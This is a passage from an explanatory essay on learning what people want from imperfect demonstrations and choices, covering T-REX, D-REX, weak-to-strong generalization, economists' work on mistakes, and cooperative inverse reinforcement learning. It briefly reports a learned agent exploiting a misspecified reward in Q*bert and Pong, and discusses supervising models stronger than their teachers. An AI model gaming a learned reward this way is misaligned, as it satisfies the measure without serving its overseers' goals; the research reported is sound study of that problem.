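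All of these gains depend on the experts making different errors, writing about different subjects or knowing different pieces of an answer.

### Learning from better and worse attempts

Comparing a single teacher's attempts can also help a learner, because some go better than others. Suppose the person who keeps missing deadlines started one paper two weeks early, the next three weeks early and a third four weeks early, and says that each went better than the one before. A learner that copied the best attempt would start four weeks early, but a learner that compared all three might conclude that starting earlier helps, and start the next paper five weeks early.

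Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX. The learner receives several demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to assign a reward to each situation, so that better demonstrations have higher total rewards. The training uses the same formula that developers fit to raters' choices between chatbot answers, with each demonstration's total reward as its score. T-REX compares short clips as well as whole demonstrations, so a dozen demonstrations provide thousands of comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour that maximises the learned reward.

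A ranking of demonstrations rules out some reward functions that fit any behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every demonstration look perfect, but it gives no reason to rank one above another.

The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game, they took 12 demonstrations from a program that was still learning to play and ranked them by score, but hid the scores from T-REX. The table gives average scores from the best of three training runs.

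| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, but high scores did not always mean it had learned the right reward. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the real score poorly, and the program did well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board for points. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

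With demonstrations from human beginners, T-REX beat the best human attempt in three of five games. It also works with imperfect rankings. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of comparisons. When paid workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, they ranked 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. But the errors in the hopping task were random swaps. If rankers consistently preferred flashy play to high scores, the learned reward would favour flashy play.

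### Creating a ranking by adding noise

Often nobody has ranked the demonstrations, so *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that generates a ranking automatically. D-REX trains a program to copy the teacher, then makes the copy act at random more and more often, assuming that more randomness means worse performance. T-REX learns a reward from the resulting order. Anything that becomes rarer as the randomness increases is probably something the teacher was trying to achieve. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, D-REX could perform much better than the demonstrator without any human rankings.

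The paper also gives a condition that guarantees better performance than the teacher's:

V(best) − V(teacher) > d + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The left side is how far the teacher falls short of the best possible total reward. On the right, ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, γ is the discount factor for future rewards, and d measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best behaviour. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the last term is 2, so the guarantee applies only if the teacher's mistakes lose more than 2 in total reward. A poor teacher leaves more room for improvement, but the learner still has to infer the reward accurately.

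The automatic ranking assumes that the teacher does better than chance, which is easy to satisfy in a video game but not when the teacher has a systematic bias. The smoker accepts 73% of cigarettes, while someone choosing at random would accept 50%. Adding noise therefore reduces the smoking, and D-REX would rate cigarettes as good for this person. The ranking is backwards because the smoker's choices were worse than random ones.

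A more recent method uses differences in skill between demonstrators instead of a ranking. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that every demonstrator's record mixes good and bad actions in an unknown proportion. They train a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action, then use its output to estimate both the proportions and the probability that any given action is good. In simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as methods trained only on the good actions, even when these made up 5% to 15% of each record.

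But the records can't show which kind of action is good. If one driver cuts corners on 2% of turns and another on 8%, the first may be the more skilled driver, or the less skilled one if cutting corners is the right thing to do. Pan and colleagues need an expert to judge at least one action to settle this. This ambiguity is a small version of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which a reward function and its negative fit the same behaviour. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the demonstrators make equally often.

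### Strong models with weak teachers

Some AI systems may eventually do work that people can't evaluate reliably, such as writing a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this situation at OpenAI by letting a small language model stand in for the human teacher. They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, with some errors, and a much larger model learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers, which gives a ceiling for its performance. Their measure is

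performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only matches its teacher has recovered none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered by learning from the teacher's labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
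| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, but up to over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | A chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels |

Students nearly always did better than their teachers, probably because the student was a larger model that had already learned most of what it needed from general text. The labels mainly had to show it which task to perform. For example, a model that has read millions of reviews can already tell praise from complaint, so a few thousand imperfect labels are enough to show that it should report this distinction.

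A student can also learn to predict its teacher's errors. With unlimited labels and training, it would copy the teacher exactly and recover none of the gap. In the preference task, students much larger than their teachers improved early in training, then got worse before they had seen all the data once. To counter this, Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. They wanted it "to learn the intent of the supervisor, but not to imitate its mistakes". With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The research group EleutherAI tried several modifications in later experiments, and only a version of this confidence reward showed possible signs of helping consistently.

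### Which errors the student inherits

Theoretical work since then has explained how a student can improve on the labels it is trained on. Useful patterns in the labels are often easier to learn than the teacher's errors, so a student with limited time or data learns them first. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates the largest possible gain in a simplified neural network. If the teacher's squared error is 10% of the variation it has to predict, the student's can fall to about 1%, the square of 10%, but no lower. Training has to stop at the right time, or the student ends up reproducing the teacher.

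*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that limiting the number of labels can have the same effect, even when the student is no more capable than its teacher and trains for as long as it can. The student needs enough labels to learn the task, but not so many that it learns the teacher's errors. The paper cites a 2025 study of language models in which adding more labels from a teacher eventually removed the gain. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the student likewise filters out the random errors left over from the teacher's training.

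What passes through the filter depends on the student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split each teacher's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the simplest case, where the student is a linear model, the average squared errors are

teacher's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = A + representable part

Here A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, because it can't fully represent the truth. The student inherits exactly the part of the teacher's error that it can represent.

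For example, suppose house prices rise in a straight line with floor area, and the student can only fit straight lines. One teacher's estimates alternate between $20,000 too high and $20,000 too low. Another teacher's are always $10,000 too high. The second teacher is more accurate, but a student that learns from it will overvalue every house by $10,000. A student that learns from the first will be almost exactly right, because no straight line can follow the alternating errors. The most accurate teacher is not always the best to learn from. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the teachers' average squared error is 5 both times, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

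To choose between teachers, a learner needs to know which part of their errors it will inherit. Comparing the teachers' answers can't fully reveal this, because disagreements show how their errors differ but not which errors they share. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that fit the same answers from two teachers. A student that learns from the first teacher does better than that teacher under one truth and worse under the other. A limited number of correct labels can settle the question, and the number needed depends on the unresolved differences between the teachers' students, not on how many features the student uses.

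The 11 teachers with identical errors are an extreme case. They never disagree, so without correct labels a learner can't distinguish them from 11 teachers who are always right.

### Learning which labels to trust

A learner can also judge each label separately. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer is correct from that model's internal activity as it finishes answering. The network learns from questions with known answers. The researchers then apply it to new questions and train the stronger model on the answers with the highest predicted chance of being right.

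This nearly closed the gap that Burns and colleagues had found. In one test on general-knowledge questions, the strong model scored 79.4% before training, 86.0% after learning from a random selection of the weak model's answers, 87.1% after learning from the trusted ones, and 87.0% after learning from the correct answers. Across eight such combinations of teacher and student, the trusted answers did about as well as correct ones in five and significantly better in one. On competition mathematics, the teacher solved only about 4% of the problems. Its student improved from 10.9% to 22.0% after learning from trusted answers, and to 22.9% after learning from correct ones.

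The method worked when the new questions had the same format as the ones it had learned from, such as multiple choice. It worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also requires someone to have marked the original answers as right or wrong.

### What a better score says about goals

Most of these tests have a set measure of success. A chess game has a winner, an Atari game has a score, and a multiple-choice question has an answer key. The experiments show that a learner can become more skilled than its teachers at a task whose goal is already fixed. T-REX comes closest to inferring a goal, since it never sees the score, but it relies on a ranking from someone who knows which attempts were better.

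When people's goals differ, a vote can remove preferences along with mistakes. If seven of eleven colleagues order meat for lunch and four order vegetarian food, a model that imitates them at a low temperature will order meat for everyone, even though the four made no mistake. Similarly, a grandparent may play chess badly on purpose so that a child can win. A model that replaced those moves with the popular ones would play better chess but would no longer be letting the child win.

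Another difficulty with Burns and colleagues' preference task, besides its poor results, is that its "correct" labels are the choices human raters made. A student that recovered the whole gap would predict those choices as well as a strong model can, including any that came from haste or a liking for flattery, and those predictions would be marked correct.

Burns and colleagues also expect human errors to be harder to filter out than a small language model's. Their strong models may never have learned how a weaker model goes wrong, but future models will probably know a lot about human behaviour. Centaur, which predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, suggests that language models can already represent many recurring human errors. According to Li and Cai's theory, a student inherits the errors it can already represent.

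If all the teachers share such an error, the student has no reason to treat it as an error. Suppose 11 people each allow two weeks for papers that take four. The most popular plan and the average plan are then both two weeks. A learner that studied only those plans would confidently allow two weeks for the next paper.

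## What further evidence can show that a choice was a mistake?

Those 11 people might plan as they do because they have a false belief about how long the work takes, or because they like missing deadlines. If someone offered each of them a bet on when they would finish the next paper, they would bet on two weeks and lose. That would be evidence of a false belief, because hardly anybody wants to lose money.

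Some economists use evidence like this to improve on revealed preference, the traditional method of inferring what people want from their choices by assuming they choose what is best for them. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin argue that choices alone could not show what makes people better off even if nobody made mistakes. A person who always shares when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only because she would feel guilty otherwise. In the second case she would be happier if the chance never came up, but her choices are the same in both.

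Letting her choose which options to have doesn't always reveal a mistake. Someone might be happier in a house without sweets but never ask for them to be removed, because that would mean admitting to being too weak to resist them. Kőszegi and Rabin's most extreme example is a person who always picks cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were the only option. No choice could refute this, because every choice includes an alternative. Economists reject the idea on the basis of common sense, an assumption that behaviour can't test. Kőszegi and Rabin, like Armstrong and Mindermann, conclude that such assumptions are unavoidable, but think a few modest ones are enough to identify preferences and mistakes together.

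### Betting on a coin

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, set out a three-step method. The researcher first finds a situation in which a person's preferences are obvious, so that the person's bets reveal their beliefs. The researcher then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, the researcher looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains the person's behaviour elsewhere.

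In the main example, Fiona has watched a fair coin land heads six times in a row. To find out how likely she thinks tails is on the next flip, a researcher asks her to name a number q between 0 and 1, then draws a number r at random from the same range. If r is below q, Fiona bets on tails, and if tails comes up, she wins $1 with probability 1 − r. Otherwise she bets on heads, and if heads comes up, she wins $1 with probability r.

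Suppose Fiona believes that tails has probability p. Betting on tails then gives her a p(1 − r) chance of winning, and betting on heads gives her a (1 − p)r chance. The first is larger exactly when p is greater than r, so she does best by naming her true belief, q = p. Both bets have the same prize, so the researcher doesn't need to know how much she values money or how she feels about risk, only that she prefers a better chance of winning and doesn't care how the coin lands.

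Fiona names 0.5 if she has seen no flips, 0.55 after six heads, and 0.45 after six tails. She may be committing the gambler's fallacy, believing that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Or she may know the coin is fair but enjoy betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails, with no preference before the first flip. Both explanations fit every bet, but Kőszegi and Rabin consider the second too strange to take seriously.

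Once we know what Fiona believes about the coin, we can infer her preferences from her other choices. If she has just seen six heads and would rather have blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse, she must like blueberries more, because she has assigned them to tails, the outcome she thinks is more likely. If she simply enjoyed betting on changes, this choice would not show which fruit she prefers.

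The same correction works for attitudes to risk. Fiona and her friend Giles both value an amount of money at its square root, so each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, but Giles knows that past flips don't matter. Suppose they can choose between $100 on heads and $120 on tails, or $121 on heads and $100 on tails. For Giles, the first option is worth 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √120, or about 10.48, and the second is worth 10.5, so he takes the second. After six heads, Fiona gives heads a weight of 0.45 and tails 0.55. The first option is then worth about 10.52 to her and the second 10.45, so she takes the first. If an observer assumed that she knew the odds, her attitude to money would seem to change with every run of flips. Taking her actual belief into account lets the observer see that she values money exactly as Giles does.

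### Betting on oneself

People can also bet on what they will do. The person picks an option in advance, and the researcher pays them a small amount only if they later choose it. Someone who bets on exercising and then always watches television has a false belief about their own self-control.

Such a bet could distinguish the two gym members whom Skalse and Abate's learner could not tell apart. The one who wants the benefits of exercise would bet on exercising, and the one who just likes having a membership would bet on going home.

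Some evidence suggests that people mispredict their future wishes in this way. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2002 experiment by Giordano and colleagues, who asked people with long experience of heroin addiction how much they would pay to receive a dose of a heroin substitute at a fixed future time. Those who were craving a drug when asked offered significantly more than those who were not, even though the future situation was the same.

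But bets reveal beliefs only under certain conditions. An investor whose savings are in shares may bet on a crash because money would be worth more to her after one, even if she thinks a crash is unlikely. Somebody who watches television 75% of the time might sensibly bet that they will exercise, to give themselves an incentive to do it more often. Kőszegi and Rabin say they have not found a way to measure beliefs in the second case.

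A more serious problem is that a bet can reveal a mistake without revealing what the person wants. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who prefers to give birth without anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for it during labour. Her prediction was clearly wrong. She may have failed to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is the one to respect. Or she may have understood it but been unable to carry out her plan, and would be better off held to her earlier choice. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that the two explanations predict differently.

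### Which choices deserve deference

The economist Douglas Bernheim doubts that researchers usually know enough about how people decide to build the kind of theory this method needs. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), he gives an example in which even a perfect predictive theory would not be enough. Suppose people always pick the option with the highest value of s among those whose value of u is above some threshold. If s measures how noticeable an option is and u measures how good it is, people take the most noticeable of the acceptable options. If s measures how good an option is and u measures how noticeable it is, people take the best of the options they notice. The formula predicts the same choices under both readings, but which options count as good for people depends on the reading.

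In Bernheim's own approach, which grew out of earlier work with Antonio Rangel, an analyst first decides which choices deserve deference and then compares options using only those choices. Every choice counts by default, because people know their own experience better than anyone else does. A choice stops counting if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information they had, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding.

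For example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she misremembers and takes the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. If she would take the red box after looking again, her first choice was a mistake. If she would still take the yellow one, she was confused but made no mistake.

This definition avoids a common circularity, in which mistakes are choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, and true preferences are whatever the person chooses when not mistaken. Instead of true preferences, which he doesn't think exist in people's heads, Bernheim uses evidence about what the person understood. An analyst can ask Norma what she thinks is in the boxes before she chooses. Her remarks afterwards can also help if they show a misunderstanding, as "I thought there were bananas in this one" does. "I wish I had picked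 the red box" is not enough, because she may have changed her mind.

The same test applies to American visitors to London who look left and step into traffic coming from the right. Bernheim calls this a mistake because the visitors looked only to the left, said afterwards "I thought it was safe to cross", and wait for traffic when they look both ways. Calling it a mistake because nobody wants to be hit by a bus would instead assume that we already know their goal.

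He also uses such evidence where Kőszegi and Rabin's bets can't show a mistake. Suppose Norma will pay at most $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she has passed a physics test. Nobody knows her real chance of passing, and she may value money more if she fails and needs consoling. But if she recalls passing 70% of her earlier science tests when she really passed 90%, an analyst can correct her memory and ask again what she would pay. If she now offers $80, and further questions reveal no other errors, the analyst uses her second answer instead of her first.

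### Why inconsistency is not enough

Bernheim argues that two well-informed choices can conflict without either being a mistake. He thinks people have no complete ranking of options to consult, so they weigh the different parts of an experience only when they have to choose. The weights may depend on what the situation brings to mind.

He illustrates this with an experiment he ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi. One investment turns $10 into a larger sum at 6% interest a day, compounded for 15 days. Another pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth the same, because 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 24. If Norman will pay more for the second, the difference alone doesn't show which price is wrong. If he also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has a reason to ignore his price for the first investment and keep his price for the second.

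The researchers used this comparison to evaluate a lesson on compound interest. The lesson improved people's knowledge, and on average they raised their prices for the investments they had been undervaluing. Yet their decisions were no better overall. They had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson and raised their prices whether or not those prices had been too low. So a change in the right direction is weak evidence that someone has stopped making a mistake.

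When the remaining choices still conflict, Bernheim counts option x as better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If Norman's lowest selling price for a pair of football tickets varies between $50 and $60 depending on how someone asks, using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him, and the analyst doesn't try to narrow the range. Bernheim and Rangel proved that this is the only rule that avoids circular rankings, respects every unambiguous choice and never overrules a choice that passed the first step.

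The main objection is that such a rule may settle very little, since people's choices vary greatly with how options are presented. Bernheim accepts that this will sometimes happen, but he thinks admitting ignorance is better than inventing a preference. Anyone who wants a more definite answer can return to the first step and look for more evidence of misunderstanding.

He also argues that the range can be narrow even when behaviour looks very inconsistent. Many American workers stay with whatever pension contribution their employer sets as the default, as if changing it were extremely burdensome. Researchers got similar estimates of how good a default is whether they counted this burden as real or attributed it to procrastination or inattention. This is because only workers who change their contribution bear the burden, and they tend to be the ones for whom it is small.

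The rule helps least when people's choices are inconsistent over time. Someone who plans to wait for $110 but takes $100 on the day may understand both options, in which case both choices count and the rule doesn't rank either sum above the other. Many economists would side with the earlier plan, but Bernheim suspects that they may just be hard workers who think other people should live as they do. He makes an exception for addiction. He and Rangel cite evidence that addictive substances disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, causing it to exaggerate the connection between cue and reward. An analyst can therefore disregard choices that people make in the presence of drug-related cues. A learner could use the same evidence to discount some of a smoker's choices, however often the smoker makes them.

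### Asking people which rules they want to follow

A researcher can also let people judge their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly Ohio State undergraduates. They first showed participants six axioms, or basic rules of rational choice, as diagrams with coloured circles standing for lotteries. One was transitivity, which requires anyone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. For each axiom, participants could let the rule make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves. One randomly selected decision from the whole experiment determined their pay, which averaged about $14, including $7 for turning up. About 85% accepted a typical axiom.

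Participants then chose between lotteries that often lead people to break these axioms. For example, someone might choose a 20% chance of $10 over either a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $7, but take the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 lottery is removed. This breaks an axiom called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing an option the person didn't pick should not change their choice. Participants who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it. The difference was not statistically significant.

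Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant where their lottery choices conflicted with the rules they had accepted. Participants could change a lottery choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone. In 47% of 468 conflicts they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they dropped the rule. In the first case Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original lottery choice as a mistake by the person's own standards, and in the second they count accepting the rule as one.

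An obvious worry is that people who see their inconsistency on a screen will feel that they ought to remove it. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck had also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that someone who chooses A over B and B over C must choose C over A. Only about 10% of participants accepted a typical one. The researchers later repeated the experiment online with 500 people and a single axiom, independence. It requires someone who prefers A to B to prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. The table shows how people dealt with the conflicts. (In the remaining cases they changed something but stayed inconsistent.)

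| Rule that the choices broke | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the lottery choice to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, laboratory | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

In the laboratory, people were much more willing to change their choices to follow a sensible rule than an absurd one, which a general urge to be consistent can't explain. Online, they were equally willing to do so for either kind. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the online result to less attentive participants, but it also means that the online revisions aren't evidence that people regarded breaking the independence axiom as a mistake.

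Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found a reliable difference between an axiom and its opposite for only two of the six, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then tested the latter online with 451 new participants. People who had accepted the axiom and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for its opposite. In the original laboratory data the figures were 71% and 17%. Bayle and colleagues suggest that most violations went uncorrected online because people may not recognise a violation when the axiom is complicated, even after someone has pointed it out.

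People may also break some axioms on purpose. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the absurd rules in the original experiment made the axioms look better by comparison, and that people weren't reminded of reasons to reject the axioms. Their version left out the absurd rules, used lotteries where people might have a reason to violate an axiom, and let everyone revise any of their answers.

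In one problem, two lotteries each pay €30 with a probability of 20%, but the first pays €9 with a probability of 42% and the second pays €9 with a probability of only 38%. The first is clearly better by the usual standards. But the same random number determines both payoffs, and for a fifth of the possible numbers the first lottery pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would bitterly regret missing the €30 might deliberately choose the second.

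Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later changed the lottery choice and ended up endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept the choice and rejected the axiom. About 70% of the violations that clearly fit one category were intentional. Some of those people may have misunderstood the axiom rather than disagreed with it, and this classification doesn't separate the two. The balance between mistakes and deliberate choices also changed a great deal with the design of the experiment. Similarly, if a learner asked people to review their own choices, the way it asked would affect how many mistakes they admitted to.

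Such a review also catches only choices that conflict with each other or with a rule. The people who always allow two weeks for a paper break no rule, so they would have nothing to reconcile.

### Teachers who know that they are teaching

A person who knows that a machine is learning from them can choose what to show it, as well as answer its questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows. The robot therefore has a reason to learn what the person wants, and the person has a reason to help it learn.

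In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot watches, and can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone simply doing the task would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot can infer that the person values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 at the start, the person raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

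| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 51.00 |

By the same calculation, making one of each is best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. That choice would look like a small mistake to anyone who judged the person's work on its own, but no limitation caused it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found something similar in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator who went straight for the best reward showed the robot little besides where that reward was, while one who was teaching also visited another good area on the way.

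A learner that expects to be taught can draw stronger conclusions, including from what the teacher leaves out. If a person walks straight past a park, the learner may reason that anyone who liked parks would have made a point of going in. This is a good inference if the person is teaching, but not if they are just on their way to work.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer when the learner doesn't know whether the person is teaching. They call a person who simply does the task literal, and one who chooses informative actions pedagogic. A literal learner responds as well as possible to a literal person. A pedagogic person adapts to that learner, and a pedagogic learner responds as well as possible to that person. If U(person, learner) is the reward that the two earn together, then

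U(literal, pedagogic) ≤ U(literal, literal) ≤ U(pedagogic, literal) ≤ U(pedagogic, pedagogic)

The first inequality holds because no learner can do better with a literal person than the literal learner does. The second holds because the pedagogic person changes their behaviour only in ways that raise the shared reward. The third holds because no learner can do better with a pedagogic person than the pedagogic learner does. A pedagogic learner can therefore get the highest reward if it is right about the person, and the lowest if it is wrong. A literal learner loses nothing if the person turns out to be teaching, and may gain, so the literal assumption is safer. Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data supported this conclusion.

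The proof assumes that the person's teaching helps the literal learner. A teacher who misunderstands how the robot learns could hinder its learning, for example by exaggerating a movement that the robot then copies exactly.

A robot can also ask for the demonstrations it needs. People who demonstrate a task often neglect some feature of it, such as how close a full cup passes to a laptop, and a robot that learns from them may conclude that they don't care about that feature. In a May 2026 robot study, researchers asked for further demonstrations aimed at the neglected features. Their method fits a separate level of attention to each set of demonstrations, the original and the targeted.

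The Boltzmann formula shows the reason for fitting two levels, if β stands for attention. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person carries the cup around the laptop in 55% of ordinary demonstrations and in 88% of those where the robot has asked about the laptop. If the two sets are the same size and β is 1 in both, the combined rate of 71.5% implies that avoiding the laptop is worth about 0.9 to the person. If β is 0.1 in the first set and 1 in the second, a value of 2 explains both rates.

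The two rates show only that attention was ten times higher in the second set. To get the value of 2, the learner has to assume that β was 1 when the person was paying attention and that the question changed only the person's attention. But when a robot asks about the laptop, the person may decide that the laptop must be important, or may take an unusually wide path to make the point clear.

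## Is there a true preference underneath the mistakes?

If a robot's question can make someone care about a laptop, the answer doesn't show what that person wanted beforehand. Many economists nevertheless assume that everyone has consistent preferences hidden by mistakes. When someone's choices break the rules of rational choice, these economists look for the purified preference, the one the person would supposedly have acted on without errors in reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that in many cases there may be no such preference to find.

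### Mugs, snacks and cake

Their examples are experiments in which something apparently irrelevant changes what people choose. In one, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and said at which prices they would sell it back. Everyone left with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students who chose and $7.12 for those who sold. Owning a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, so at least one group seems to have valued it wrongly. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

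In another experiment, workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to receive a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. Again, the inconsistency doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake. Asking people what makes them happy may not settle it either, because their answers also depend on what they're thinking about at the time.

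The best-known case is a cafeteria described by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler. They popularised "nudges", which steer people by changing how options are presented, without taking any away. In the cafeteria, customers tend to choose whatever food is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so Sunstein and Thaler recommend the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". The standard is what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

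Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is in front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. On Sunstein and Thaler's account, SuperReasoner's choice is Joe's purified preference. Would that choice depend on where the cake is?

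SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. He still has to weigh enjoyment against health, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that correct reasoning always leads to a single answer. If it doesn't, he will feel drawn to whichever food is in front, just as Joe is, and he violates no principle of reasoning by taking it. He could make up a fixed ranking to be consistent, much as some raters of chatbot answers seem to make up scores on the spot, but that ranking would not be evidence of what Joe prefers.

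### A rational agent inside a shell

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts through inattention, ignorance and weak self-control. Economists have listed the distortions but have not explained how the agent reasons or where its consistent preferences come from. Psychologists can explain Joe's choices without assuming such an agent. The display directs his attention, which changes how much weight he gives to taste and health. Calling one pattern of attention "correct" adds nothing to this explanation.

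The inner agent might be what psychologists call System 2, the slow, reflective part of thinking, as opposed to the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help System 1 when it runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

They also criticise a statistical form of purification similar to the machine-learning methods for inferring biases. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered questions about risky treatments, but the answers conflict. The doctor fits a model in which the patient gives some probabilities too much weight and others too little, then replaces those weights with the true probabilities and works out what the patient would have chosen.

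Infante and colleagues apply this method to the Allais paradox. People first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble that gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many take the certain money in the first case and the chance of the larger prize in the second. This violates expected utility theory, which values a gamble by averaging the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The correction treats these people as if they misjudged the probabilities, but they have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly. Their choices may only show that people don't reason by calculating averages, rather than revealing a false belief as Fiona's bets on the coin did.

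Leonard Savage, who developed the theory's axioms, made the same pair of choices when he first saw the problem. He then restated both gambles as a draw from 100 lottery tickets and noticed that the options in each pair differed only if one of 11 tickets came up. Considering just those tickets, he preferred the sure $500,000, so he reversed his second choice and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues accept that he found preferences he could live with. But he did so by trusting his reaction to a third version of the problem over his reactions to the first two, and they see no reason why this had to lead to the one correct answer.

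### Joe at the counter and Joe at the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose term "preference purification" the critics had borrowed, replied that the idea doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes these ordinary facts as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, so we can infer that his purified preference is for fruit. Hausman also suggested using experiments that present the options without bias to find out people's preferences.

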